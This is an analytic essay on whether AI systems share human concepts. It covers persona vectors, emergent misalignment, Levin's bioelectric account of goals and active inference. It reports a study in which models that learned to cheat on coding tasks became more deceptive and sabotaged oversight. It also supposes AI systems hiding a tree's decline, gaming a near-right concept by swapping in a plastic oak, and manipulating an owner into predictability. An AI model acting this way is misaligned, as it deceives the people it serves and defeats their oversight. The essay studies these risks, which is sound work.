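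*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found a partly shared set of directions in Qwen2.5 models rather than one universal axis. Training a small add-on to the network moved its activity towards the misaligned persona, while training all the weights moved it away. Nadaf also cites an experiment in which steering a model away from such a direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the steering. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives more grounds for scepticism. It found that misalignment depended on minor properties of the training data, and it found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Models had seemed to recover after a few good examples, but much of this came from differences in answer length, and the models could become misaligned again once the lengths matched.

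There is therefore better evidence that some directions can change a model's general character than there is for any particular account of how training uses them. Engineers who planned to monitor one direction would have to check that it still plays the same role after each kind of training.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find a direction for a chosen trait without making a model misaligned first. Chen and colleagues introduced these directions, called persona vectors, in 2025, for traits that included evil and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version of the method to find out when the vectors appear. They prompted a model to continue a text in a way that showed the trait, and then in a way that showed its opposite. A second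 model checked the results. They subtracted the model's average activity in one set from its average activity in the other:

*v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋

They steered the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activity *h* as it wrote:

*h* → *h* + *c* μ *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here μ is the typical size of the model's activity, so *c* sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that size.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to 17 stages in the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and to versions that had been trained further. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of the initial training, and vectors from early stages could still steer the finished assistant. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector had barely appeared by the end of initial training. The researchers found a broadly similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

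This supports the idea that prediction alone gives a network simple representations of broad traits, as alignment by default requires. It also shows that steering reveals little about a concept's exact content. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees, yet both steered the model towards the same trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge pointed in quite different directions from a vector made to reduce sycophancy, but they reduced it 68% as much in one model and 98% as much in another. If several directions have nearly the same effect in a test, the test can't show which of them, if any, represents the concept the engineers want.

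### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to read out a model's concepts without choosing them in advance. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, measures how each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", even if it hasn't mentioned them.

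Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of the brain's activity that people can report and reason with. It explains the comparison by contrasting a deliberate plan to go shopping with the automatic adjustment of one's posture. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate the representations in a band of the network's middle layers.

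The method could help overseers find concepts that nobody thought to look for, because it starts from how a model's internal activity affects its words. It would also be a natural way to look for the target in a retargeting scheme. But it selects representations by their effect on language, and a tree-care system could have a readable concept of health yet decide where to cut using processes that it never puts into words. Knowing that a system can report a concept also doesn't show whether the system is trying to bring it about, prevent it or merely describe it.

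### Knowing and valuing

An AI system could share people's concepts without sharing their goals. Two chess players can share every concept they use, including material advantage and king safety, while each tries to defeat the other. A shared concept could even make deception easier, because a system that understood exactly what the oak's owner means by "healthy" could use that knowledge to hide the tree's decline from her. If training penalises bad behaviour only when people notice it, the system may learn that people dislike the behaviour without learning to avoid it.

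The persona experiments show this gap between having a concept and acting on it inside a single network. Nadaf found directions for a reckless speaker in a model that gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions before harmful training. In OLMo-3, later training on people's preferences reduced the effect of the evil vector but didn't remove it. The finished assistant still had the concept but acted on it less readily.

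A defender can reply that the hypothesis, if true, would make an AI's goals easier to state and inspect, though it was never meant to guarantee good ones. An overseer would more easily recognise a hostile plan if it were expressed in concepts she shares. This is a fair reply for interpretation and retargeting, but it isn't enough for alignment by default, which also needs the training process to turn the right concept into the AI's goal.

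Training may instead teach the system to pursue whatever developers measure. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no misalignment on the main test, but were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in them. When models were trained on a mix of good and bad data, this feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, even though the models' answers showed no misalignment at that level. Shared concepts may therefore give early warning of misalignment even when they fail to guide training. Wang and colleagues note that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

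### Whether values are natural abstractions

A method that reliably turned concepts into goals would still need a suitable concept. One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* distinguished two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, and a person shown ten examples of it might not recognise them as examples of anything. The second is whatever people call human values, which a model can learn from text, but the result is a contradictory mixture. The reviewer expected that a system maximising the "human values" of the average YouTube video would produce many displays of virtue but do little to improve anyone's life.

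Wentworth agreed about the values but kept his claim about their inputs. Shared concepts therefore help more with some goals than with others. The owner's wish for a healthy oak concerns a fairly definite object, but how much of a neighbour's sunlight the oak may block depends on a trade-off between people. An AI could have the concepts of "tree" and "neighbour" without knowing how to make that trade-off.

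A second reviewer thought the argument was still useful if values are merely simpler to describe with a predictor's concepts than with raw data. A system would then need fewer examples to learn them, though it would still need some, along with a correct account of how the examples relate to what people value. The first reviewer preferred to aim at narrower concepts, such as following human norms or trying to do what the programmer wants. These may be easier to learn, but a mistake in them could be just as dangerous in a system that searches hard enough for ways to satisfy them.

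### Strong optimisation of a nearly right concept

Suppose the system's concept of health agrees with the owner's about 9,999 in every 10,000 possible plans. These plans vary evenly in value to her from 0 to 10. The remaining plan in every 10,000 replaces the oak with a convincing plastic copy. It is worth −10 to her, but the system's concept scores it above all the others. The system evaluates a number of randomly chosen plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

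| Plans considered | Chance of replacing the oak | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.07 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.70 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.09 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −2.64 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | −10.00 |

At first, considering more plans helps the owner, because the system finds better ordinary ones. Beyond about 70 plans, searching further lowers the average value, because the growing risk of finding a plan that the concept misjudges outweighs the small gains. Testing the concept beforehand would probably not reveal the error. If the owner checked its judgement of 1,000 random plans, she would have a 90% chance of finding no mistake.

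A nearly right concept doesn't always fail in this way. Suppose the true values of plans and the concept's errors are independent and both follow bell curves. If the concept's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, the highest-scoring plan out of 10,000 will be about 3.5 standard deviations better than average, compared with about 3.9 for a perfect concept. Searching through more plans would keep improving the result. The danger comes from rare errors that produce very high scores, and a system that invents unusual plans is especially likely to find them.

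Defenders could answer that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so a concept close to the owner's will usually be the same concept. But the theorem about natural latents allows small average errors, and rare disagreements barely change an average. If two yes-or-no concepts of health disagree about one case in 10,000, knowing one concept's verdict leaves at most about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Researchers could reasonably call that an excellent match, but the system in the example would still probably destroy the oak if it considered 10,000 plans.

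Limiting the search to 100 plans would avoid most of the harm here, and the chosen plan would score only 0.3 points below the best possible one. Developers would need to know roughly where the concept fails and be able to control how hard the system searches. The owner could also approve each plan first, if she could recognise the plastic tree from its description. Wentworth didn't consider retargeting robust enough for a superintelligence. He wanted a target chosen so that a system aimed slightly wrong would still let people correct it. He also wanted the system to be able to handle changes in its own concepts well, because otherwise the target might lose its meaning.

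## Levin's account of goals in cells, bodies and groups

Levin studies failures in which each part of a system meets its own target but the whole still breaks down. The tree-care system that swaps the oak for a plastic copy fails differently, because its own target is slightly wrong. Levin asks how cells that regulate only their own chemistry can build an organ to the right size, and why they sometimes stop cooperating. He answers that cells share information, and that the size of the goals a group can pursue depends on how far this information travels.

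### The cognitive light cone

A system's cognitive light cone is the extent in space and time of the events it can measure and tries to regulate. Levin borrowed the name from physics, and draws the cone with time on one axis and all three dimensions of space on the other. A tick's cone is tiny because it has little memory and senses only what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about something two weeks or several miles away. People plan decades ahead, and some worry about the eventual death of the sun.

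A system that looks after an oak only to earn a good rating each week has a cone about a week long and one garden wide, so a fungus that will bring down a limb in five years lies outside it. But the size of a cone doesn't show whether a goal is good. A company that plans to fell every oak in the country over thirty years has a much larger cone than the owner of one tree. The measure is also rough. Levin calls his diagram semi-quantitative and leaves the task of adding data on animals, AI systems and cancer cells to future work.

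In this scheme, an animal, its organs, its cells and the chemical networks inside the cells each have their own cone, and their goals may conflict. A multi-scale competency architecture is a system in which each of these levels can solve problems by itself. For example, if experimenters cause an extra bone to form in an embryo's hand, the nearby muscle cells, blood vessels and tendons adjust to it and build a working extra finger. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) contrasts such systems with computers, because a living cell can pursue goals outside the body, while a graphics chip does nothing outside the computer.

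This lets a simple prompt control a complicated process. In one experiment that Levin cites, 24 hours of exposure to a mixture of chemicals started limb growth that continued for 11 months.

### From one cell's voltage to the shape of an organ

Every cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. According to Physics Today's *bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure*, the voltage is 50–90 millivolts in mature cells of tissues that have stopped growing, and typically less than 30 in cells that divide rapidly, such as embryonic and cancer cells. Biologists call a cell depolarised if its voltage has fallen and hyperpolarised if it has risen.

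Gap junctions are channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells and let electrical signals through. Levin compares them to a partial, regulated fusion of the cells. Because they can open or close in response to voltage, a network of them can stay in a new state after the signal that caused it has gone, which gives the tissue a simple memory.

Levin's account of how goals grow starts with a single cell that corrects departures from the conditions it needs. He calls the size of a departure "stress". A cell on its own can respond only to what happens at its surface. Once gap junctions link it to its neighbours, it also receives signals from beyond them, and stress in one part of the tissue affects cells elsewhere. The linked cells respond to much the same information. The kind of feedback that kept one cell's chemistry steady can now correct a large-scale property such as the length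 of a limb. Levin thinks cells originally joined up because doing so made their surroundings more predictable, an idea he takes from the free-energy principle, which the next section explains.

Some observations of embryos fit this account. When experimenters disturb the signals that distinguish an early embryo's left side from its right, each side takes on a left or right identity at random, but all the cells on that side take on the same one. In developing kidneys, about ten cells normally form the circumference of a tube, but if experimenters greatly enlarge the cells, a single cell bends around to form a tube of the same diameter. These cases show that cells coordinate, and that a large-scale result can stay the same while the small-scale process changes. They don't show that gap junctions are responsible. Showing that requires experiments that block or alter the signals.

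### Cancer as a smaller self

On Levin's view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one. Both act for the benefit of a self, but the healthy cell's self is the whole body, while the cancer cell's has shrunk to a single cell. A cell whose gap junctions close no longer receives the signals that tie it to the body, and treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Its time horizon also shrinks. Healthy cells maintain a body for up to a century, often far longer than any one of them lives, while a tumour may kill the body and itself within a year. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization* (2025), which applies Levin's framework to the human sense of self, calls cancer a "morphogenetic dissociation disorder".

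If this is right, broken communication between cells should be able to cause cancer even when their genes are undamaged. Levin cites experiments in which plastic barriers between cells caused tumours, although the same plastic in powder form did not. In other experiments, depolarising one group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles made pigment cells spread like a melanoma. He infers that doctors might treat some cancers by reconnecting the cells instead of killing them.

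On this view, cancer is a failure of alignment between levels, so someone who inspected only a single cell's genes could miss it. The tree-care firm that cuts down healthy trees might fail in a similar way if the copies of the AI system that send the bills never received information about the trees' health.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Some flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut off worms' heads and tails and kept the middle pieces for up to three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Octanol changed the pattern of voltages by reducing the electrical contact between cells. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% grew a head at each end and 72% grew into normal-looking worms.

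Octanol washes out of the worms within a day, but when the researchers cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. The normal-looking worms seemed to have escaped the drug's effects, but when the researchers cut 155 of them in plain water, 23% grew two heads. Before the cut, such worms had normal anatomy, stem cell distribution and activity in the head and tail genes that the team checked. But the ones that later grew two heads had depolarised tails, whereas in untreated worms only the head end is depolarised.

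Durant and colleagues then tried to reverse the change with a drug that hyperpolarises the tissue. Of 102 two-headed worms that they cut and treated, 34% grew back with one head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms in the control group kept growing two heads. Among the normal-looking worms, the drug reduced the share that grew two heads to 1%.

In the experiments, a brief treatment moved worms from one lasting state to another, and a drug that changes voltage moved about a third of them back. Levin describes this as rewriting the worm's memory of its target shape. The paper also calls it a switch with two stable states, which requires less interpretation. By Levin's definition the worms have a goal, since they restore the two-headed shape after injury and then stop growing, but doing so requires only feedback.

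Drugs can have unintended effects, but suppressing three gap-junction genes also produced two heads. The voltage dye reached only the outermost layers of cells, so it is unclear which tissues store the altered state. Durant and colleagues think lasting changes in gene regulation may also contribute.

### Tumours in frog embryos

Frog embryos offer a more direct test of the claim about cancer. Levin and Chernet (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, found that tumour-like growths in these embryos are depolarised. This left open whether raising the voltage would prevent the growths.

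In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), Chernet and Levin injected one cell of a 16-cell embryo with RNA from a cancer-causing gene. This produces growths in up to half of embryos. In some embryos they also injected a distant cell with RNA for a channel that hyperpolarises cells. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (2016), Chernet, Adams and colleagues instead gave the cells with the cancer gene a light-sensitive pump or channel, so they could choose when to change the voltage.

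| Cancer gene | How researchers raised the voltage | Where | Result compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xrel3 | Potassium channel | Distant cells | 35% fewer embryos with growths |
| Gli1 | Potassium channel | Distant cells | 29% fewer |
| KRAS | Extra chloride in the water | Cells with suitable channels | 38% fewer |
| KRAS | Light-driven pump | Cells with the cancer gene | 32% fewer |
| KRAS | Light-gated channel | Cells with the cancer gene | 31% fewer |
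| KRAS | Light-gated channel, after growths had formed | Cells in the growths | 31% more embryos whose growths became normal tissue |

The figure for Xrel3 comes from the paper's main text, while a caption gives 39%. All these percentages are relative, so if half of the untreated embryos had growths, a 35% reduction would still leave growths in about a third of the treated ones. The effect is real but partial, and it compares well with that of drugs. When Chernet and colleagues tested three promising cancer drugs on existing growths, none did better than no treatment.

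In many of the embryos without growths, the cancer gene's protein was still present, so voltage affects whether the gene causes a growth. But every growth began with a cancer gene, and these experiments don't show that lost communication started any of them. The long-range effect also seems to work differently from the mechanism in Levin's theory. Chernet and Levin traced it to butyrate, a small molecule that bacteria in the tadpole apparently produce. In their model, voltage changes how butyrate moves in and out of cells, and butyrate then alters gene activity. This is evidence for control at a distance, but not for gap junctions bringing stray cells back into a larger electrical network.

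The review *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* (2026) describes disturbed voltage as a consequence of cancer genes and, in certain contexts, also as a cause of malignant behaviour.

### Sorting without a controller

Living cells are so complicated that an unknown mechanism could always explain what they do, so Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied a system with no hidden parts in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*. They compared the order of organs along a body to a list of numbers in increasing order. Normally a single program with access to the whole list moves the numbers. They instead gave every number its own rule. In one version, a number swaps places with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger. They also "froze" some numbers, which then did not move when the rule required it.

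For lists of 100 numbers, local versions of two standard sorting methods needed about as many swaps as the usual versions. When some numbers were frozen, the local versions sorted more reliably. Zhang and colleagues also report two behaviours that nobody programmed. The list sometimes became less sorted before it became more sorted. They call this delayed gratification and interpret it as a way around a frozen number. And when some numbers in a list followed one rule and the rest followed another, those with the same rule tended to gather.

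Whether sorting shows delayed gratification depends on how one measures progress. The study measures sortedness as the share of numbers larger than their left neighbour, with the first number always counted as correct. The table shows how a list of four numbers, none of them frozen, changes as neighbours in the wrong order swap places.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs of numbers in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
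| 3 4 1 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls at the first swap, even though there is no obstacle and the number of misplaced pairs falls at every step. A temporary drop is therefore not evidence of a detour around an obstacle. That evidence has to come from comparing lists with and without frozen numbers.

The clustering may also have an ordinary explanation. One rule lets a number jump to a distant position, while another moves it one place at a time, so numbers with the same rule may pass through the same region together. Position in the sorted list depends only on the numbers' values, so if the researchers assigned the rules at random, any clustering has to disappear by the end. In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim raises another objection,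 which he credits to a podcast by Brett Hall. He argues that once each number acts on a local rule, the system is no longer the classical algorithm, so its behaviour reveals nothing hidden in that algorithm.

The study does show that simple parts can produce and repair an overall order without a controller. This is useful to anyone who designs groups of machines, whether or not they call that order the group's goal.

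### What Levin proposes for AI

Levin's framework does not depend on what a system is made of, so he applies it to machines as well as cells. One proposal is to widen what a system cares about. Levin sees no upper limit to the cognitive light cone, and he imagines a being whose cone is large enough for it to care about the individual welfare of a great many others. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, presents care as the driver of intelligence.

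A wider cone would help the oak's owner in one respect, because a system that planned fifty years ahead would have a reason to treat the fungus. But if its goal were still to earn good ratings, it would also have fifty years to influence the person who gives them. Widening the cone doesn't solve the pointers problem, because the system still has to care about the right things within it.

The other proposal is to build AI systems out of parts that have their own goals and share signals. Levin predicts that adaptable robots will need such parts. Most of today's robots have reliable but simple components, which he thinks is why they don't get "robot cancer". More capable parts would sometimes defect, as cells do in cancer, so this design would introduce the failure he wants to explain. He also suggested in 2019 that general AI might be impossible without systems that maintain their own internal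 state, as living things do. The success of language models since then makes this less plausible.

It is unclear how tightly a group should bind its parts. Levin says that parts that share too little never form a whole, while parts that share too much lose the differences that make them useful. Bennett offers proofs that a system adapts better when it delegates control to its lower levels, and argues that states analogous to cancer arise when a group constrains its parts too tightly. He recommends delegating as much control as possible, and compares this to armies that let units depart from orders to achieve the overall mission. His results are purely theoretical, and a more adaptable system is not necessarily safer. A billing program with more freedom could find better ways to serve the customer or better ways to overcharge her. Softmax, whose work on organic alignment is covered in a later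 section, is trying to train groups of agents to act as parts of a whole.

### What goals add to control theory

Even a thermostat has goals in Levin's sense, so a critic can ask what the word adds. A biologist could describe the whole flatworm study in terms of voltages, feedback and stable states, without mentioning memories or targets.

Levin replies that his test of prediction and control applies in both directions, so refusing to attribute cognition when doing so would be useful is as bad as attributing it when it wouldn't. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), the second part of a recent defence of his framework, argues that biologists need well-defined versions of concepts such as intelligence and cognition. It claims that approaches which play down goals can't explain results like these in a way that helps researchers control living systems or design new experiments.

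The flatworm study gives this some support. Durant and colleagues were testing whether voltage acts as a memory of body shape, and they recut normal-looking worms that other researchers would have counted as unaffected. But an engineer who asked whether the system had a second stable state could have proposed the same test.

The case for goals would be stronger if it produced a correct prediction that other models fail to make. *Collective intelligence* (2024) describes a suitable experiment, in which researchers replace half of a flatworm's stem cells with those of another species and then cut off its head. The new head might match one species, fall between the two, or keep changing shape as each set of cells remodels it. According to the paper, no existing model predicts which will happen. The paper calls the outcome a collective decision about head shape, but that description doesn't predict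 it either.

### Shared genes and a common fate

Cells evolved to cooperate under conditions that AI systems don't share. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A skin cell that stops dividing when this helps the body loses little in evolutionary terms, because the body's eggs and sperm pass on the genes they share with it. Cells also usually die with the body, apart from rare tumours that spread from one animal to another. Evolution could therefore favour cells that respond to the body's signals in ways that keep the body alive.

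An AI system and its owner have no such history. Copies of one system share their weights, which is a little like sharing genes, but this gives them something in common with each other rather than with people.

Levin distinguishes his definition of an individual from genetic definitions. He argues that when cells pursue organ-sized goals, natural selection acts less on single cells and more on groups. He could also cite the tadpoles whose pigment cells spread through the body despite normal genes. Their case suggests that shared genes aren't enough to keep cells cooperating.

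One objection is that cells may need shared genes to cooperate. A signal from the body makes a cell cooperate only because evolution shaped how the cell responds to it. If the billing copies in the tree-care firm received full reports on every oak, they might use them to work out which trees would be most profitable to fell. Levin has suggested one way to test this. He predicts that forcing single-celled organisms to make gap junctions and the proteins that control voltage could cause them to form something like a body. The result would be more relevant to AI if the cells were unrelated and their species had never lived in groups.

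### Parts that serve the whole

Even if people and AI systems could form a whole as unified as a body, people might not want to be part of it, because bodies routinely sacrifice their cells. In a human embryo, the fingers separate because the cells between them die. Levin compares the cells that surround and protect a stem cell to front-line infantry. The body holds these cells in place and prevents them from multiplying.

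Levin replies in part that a body contains many selves, and that each keeps its own identity to the extent that it limits the information it exchanges with its neighbours. This explains how parts stay distinct, but it does not protect them when their interests conflict with those of the whole. Levin also suggests that cells may leave the collective when membership causes them more stress than it relieves. In a body the result is cancer, but people often have a right to leave a firm or a country. A theory that treats both as the same shrinking of the self needs some other way to distinguish a defector from a person with a legitimate complaint.

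## Active inference and nested agents

Levin's idea that cells joined up to make their surroundings more predictable comes from the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Friston and his collaborators use one quantity, variational free energy, to describe how agents perceive, act and combine into larger agents. If they are right, the same equations describe the goals of a cell, a person and a firm.

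### Lowering free energy by revising beliefs

An agent in this theory has a generative model, which gives the probability of each hidden state of the world and of each observation in that state. Its "belief" is a probability for every hidden state, and nothing about it needs to be conscious. After an observation, the rules of probability determine the best belief, called the posterior. Calculating it exactly means adding up over all the hidden states, which takes too long in a large model. The agent instead starts from a rough belief *q* and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy:

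*F* = Σₛ *q*(*s*) ln [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*s*, *o*)] = D(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)) − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *s* is the hidden state and *o* the observation. The two versions are equal because *p*(*s*, *o*) = *p*(*s* | *o*) *p*(*o*). The first term, D, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the belief matches the posterior and positive otherwise. The second, −ln *p*(*o*), is the surprise, which is large if the model gave the observation a low probability. Free energy is therefore never less than the surprise.

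Suppose a gardener thinks an oak is equally likely to be hollow or sound. She taps the trunk and hears a dull thud, which hollow trunks produce 90% of the time and sound ones 10% of the time. The overall probability of a thud was 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

| Belief that the trunk is hollow | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
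| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Free energy is lowest at 0.9, the correct posterior, and rises again if the gardener becomes overconfident. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, also write free energy as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the belief has moved from its starting point. As the gardener's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, complexity rises from 0 to about 0.37 nats, but inaccuracy falls by more, from 1.20 to about 0.33. Friston and colleagues argue that this penalty on complexity discourages a learner from fitting noise.

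### Preferences as expected observations

The agent has to act to reduce the surprise, so that it observes something its model makes more probable, because revising a belief can't reduce it. The theory represents preferences as observations that the agent expects to make.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit uses the example of a cup of tea to explain active inference to Filan. If someone predicts that she will be holding a cup but isn't holding one, she can either drop the prediction or pick up the cup. For a few things, such as body temperature, evolution has fixed the prediction, so only action can remove the mismatch. Without such "fixed priors", an active inference system would merely make its surroundings more predictable. Kulveit guesses that most other goals come from learned predictions. For example, a person who has learned that she wears a jacket in cold weather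 predicts that she will have one on, so she takes it with her.

Suppose a tree-care system's model gives green leaves a fixed probability of 0.95 and brown leaves 0.05. Brown leaves then have a surprise of 3.00 nats and green ones 0.05, so the system has a reason to water a dry oak. To choose between actions, it compares their expected free energy:

*G* = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of the outcomes under its preferences)

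The first term makes the agent curious. The gardener's first tap yields about 0.37 nats of information on average. If an agent's dislike of bruised bark subtracts 0.2 nats per tap, it will tap once and then stop, because a second, independent tap would yield only about 0.15 nats. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. Friston and colleagues treat it as the special case where an agent has a precise preference for one outcome, reward, and hardly any for the rest.

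Because these preferences concern observations, the pointers problem returns. If a system expects to see green leaves, painted ones would meet that preference equally well. Filan raised a similar case in which someone predicts seeing a cup and looks at a picture of one. The designer could attach the preference to the hidden state "healthy" instead, but the system would then need a variable that matches the owner's concept.

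According to Kulveit, neuroscientists broadly agree that brains predict their sensory input but are more divided on whether the same machinery produces action. He and his co-authors also compared language models with active inference agents and concluded that the models mainly lacked a fast loop from their actions back to what they perceive and learn. AI agents that run code now get the results within seconds, which closes part of that loop, but the results don't usually change the model's weights straight away.

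### Blankets within blankets

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) extended the theory beyond brains. He began with the Markov blanket, the kind of statistical boundary that Wentworth used in the Telephone Theorem. Friston's blanket consists of sensory states, which affect the inside but are not affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside but are not affected by it. For a person, these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles. Friston argued that if a randomly fluctuating system has such a blanket and keeps returning to the same range of states, its inside will appear to minimise free energy, and the system will look as though it models its surroundings and acts to preserve itself.

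This argument doesn't depend on size. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, proposed that cells with blankets form organs with blankets, which form organisms with blankets, and so on at larger scales. They add that the behaviour of the whole must feed back on the parts and constrain them. An organism's blanket can also extend beyond its skin. The water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped in its hairs, couldn't survive a dive without the bubbles, so Kirchhoff and colleagues count them as part of its blanket.

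They acknowledge that the paper explores what nested blankets would imply but doesn't show that such nesting arises by itself. For that, they refer to separate simulations, which they describe as a proof of principle.

*The Problem of Meaning* gives a more exact condition for parts to form a whole. One part enables another if its actions keep the other's sensory states within the range the other needs to survive, and the parts form a whole when they enable one another. The tree-care firm could meet this condition. The copies that diagnose could supply the schedulers with the reports they need, the schedulers could supply the billers, and the income from billing could pay for all the copies' computing. The firm would then be an agent in this sense whether it pruned the customer's oak or cut it down.

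### An ecosystem of human and artificial agents

Friston and colleagues want to build AI in the same nested way. They propose connecting many agents, some of them human, rather than building one ever larger network. The agents would exchange beliefs and together form a larger intelligence. The paper presents a plan and reports no results. Friston and his colleagues all list the company VERSES AI as an affiliation.

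They illustrate this with an elephant in a dark room. One person can feel her way around and gradually work out what is there. Six people can do it sooner by telling one another what they feel, but only if they share a language and the concepts "trunk", "leg" and "tail". In the proposed network, each message would contain a probability distribution, which includes the sender's uncertainty, and labels for its source and the shared variable it concerns. Each agent would pay attention to the messages it expected to learn most from. The first practical step would be a common protocol for these messages.

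This plan depends on shared concepts as much as Wentworth's does. Friston and colleagues expect agents to come to share at least parts of their models by interacting, and they cite simulations in which this happens. Wentworth instead expects agents to share concepts because they face the same world, even if they never meet.

On alignment, the paper calls for "sympathetic" intelligence, meaning agents that can take one another's perspective and share enough of their models to coordinate. It also suggests that explicit models of this kind would be easier to audit than today's networks. But a system could take the owner's perspective to deceive her. An agent that wants a predictable world can also get one either by learning what people do or by making them do what it predicts. If the owner prunes on half her visits, at random, the system's average surprise is at least 0.69 nats per visit, but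 the system can reduce this to zero by persuading her always to follow its advice.

Friston and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn against forms of alignment that eliminate a healthy diversity of views, and they argue that a collective needs varied members to model a varied world. This gives the collective a reason to keep some diversity, but it doesn't protect any particular person's wishes. The next section takes up Richard Ngo's complaint that active inference leaves out conflict between goals.

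The roadmap allowed one year for a stage it equates with artificial general intelligence, two for sympathetic systems, and eight for a shared superintelligence. The first two periods are over, even counting from the paper's January 2024 revision. The most capable AI systems are still large trained networks, which the roadmap places at stage zero.

### Whether blankets mark real boundaries

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that a blanket in a model is not a boundary in the world. In a causal network without loops, every variable has a blanket made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Any group of variables has one too. A researcher could therefore find a valid blanket around a squirrel and the left half of an oak, but that wouldn't make the pair an agent. A second researcher who included different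 variables in the model would find different blankets.

Defenders can answer that some blankets reflect physical facts. Friston and colleagues start by observing that most things don't affect each other directly. Air temperature, for instance, directly affects a person's skin but not her internal organs. This makes the skin a better candidate for a boundary than an arbitrary line, though many other candidates remain.

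Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) found a problem with this answer in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*: a physical barrier doesn't guarantee a statistical one. Suppose a membrane releases a substance into both a cell and the fluid around it, at a rate that varies randomly. The two sides never touch, but each still contains some of what the membrane released a minute ago. The level inside therefore helps predict the level outside, even if the current release rate is known. If the release rate and the two levels fade equally fast and receive equally strong random shocks, and the membrane affects each side as strongly as the fading does, the correlation between the levels given the current release rate is 0.2. If the membrane's influence is a tenth as strong, the correlation is 0.0025.

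Aguilera and colleagues studied the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, in which every influence is fairly weak and proportional to its cause. They found approximate blankets where the influences were very weak, but exact ones only for special combinations of values. The derivation they examined also requires that the inside, the blanket and the outside are not linked by circulating flow, the kind of motion that keeps a system cycling instead of settling down. In their systems, influences between these parts therefore had to be equal in both directions. Living things rarely meet this condition. An eye, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

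Another problem is that the mathematics connects free energy to the average direction of change over many histories that share the same blanket state, but what a particular system does next also depends on its own history. In simulations that met the other conditions, a variable that followed the average direction soon diverged from the system's actual behaviour. Some proponents now claim only that systems minimise free energy on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which helps a biologist little in predicting what one animal will do.

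Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that the critics' derivations were largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual version, which describes a system by its present state, is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. This could help in the membrane example, because the two sides would be independent for someone who knew the complete history of releases. But the conjecture is unproved, and a complete history is far harder to observe than a present state. The disagreement was among people who share much of the framework, since Sakthivadivel and three of the four critics co-authored the plan for AI ecosystems.

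### A principle that fits pendulums and people

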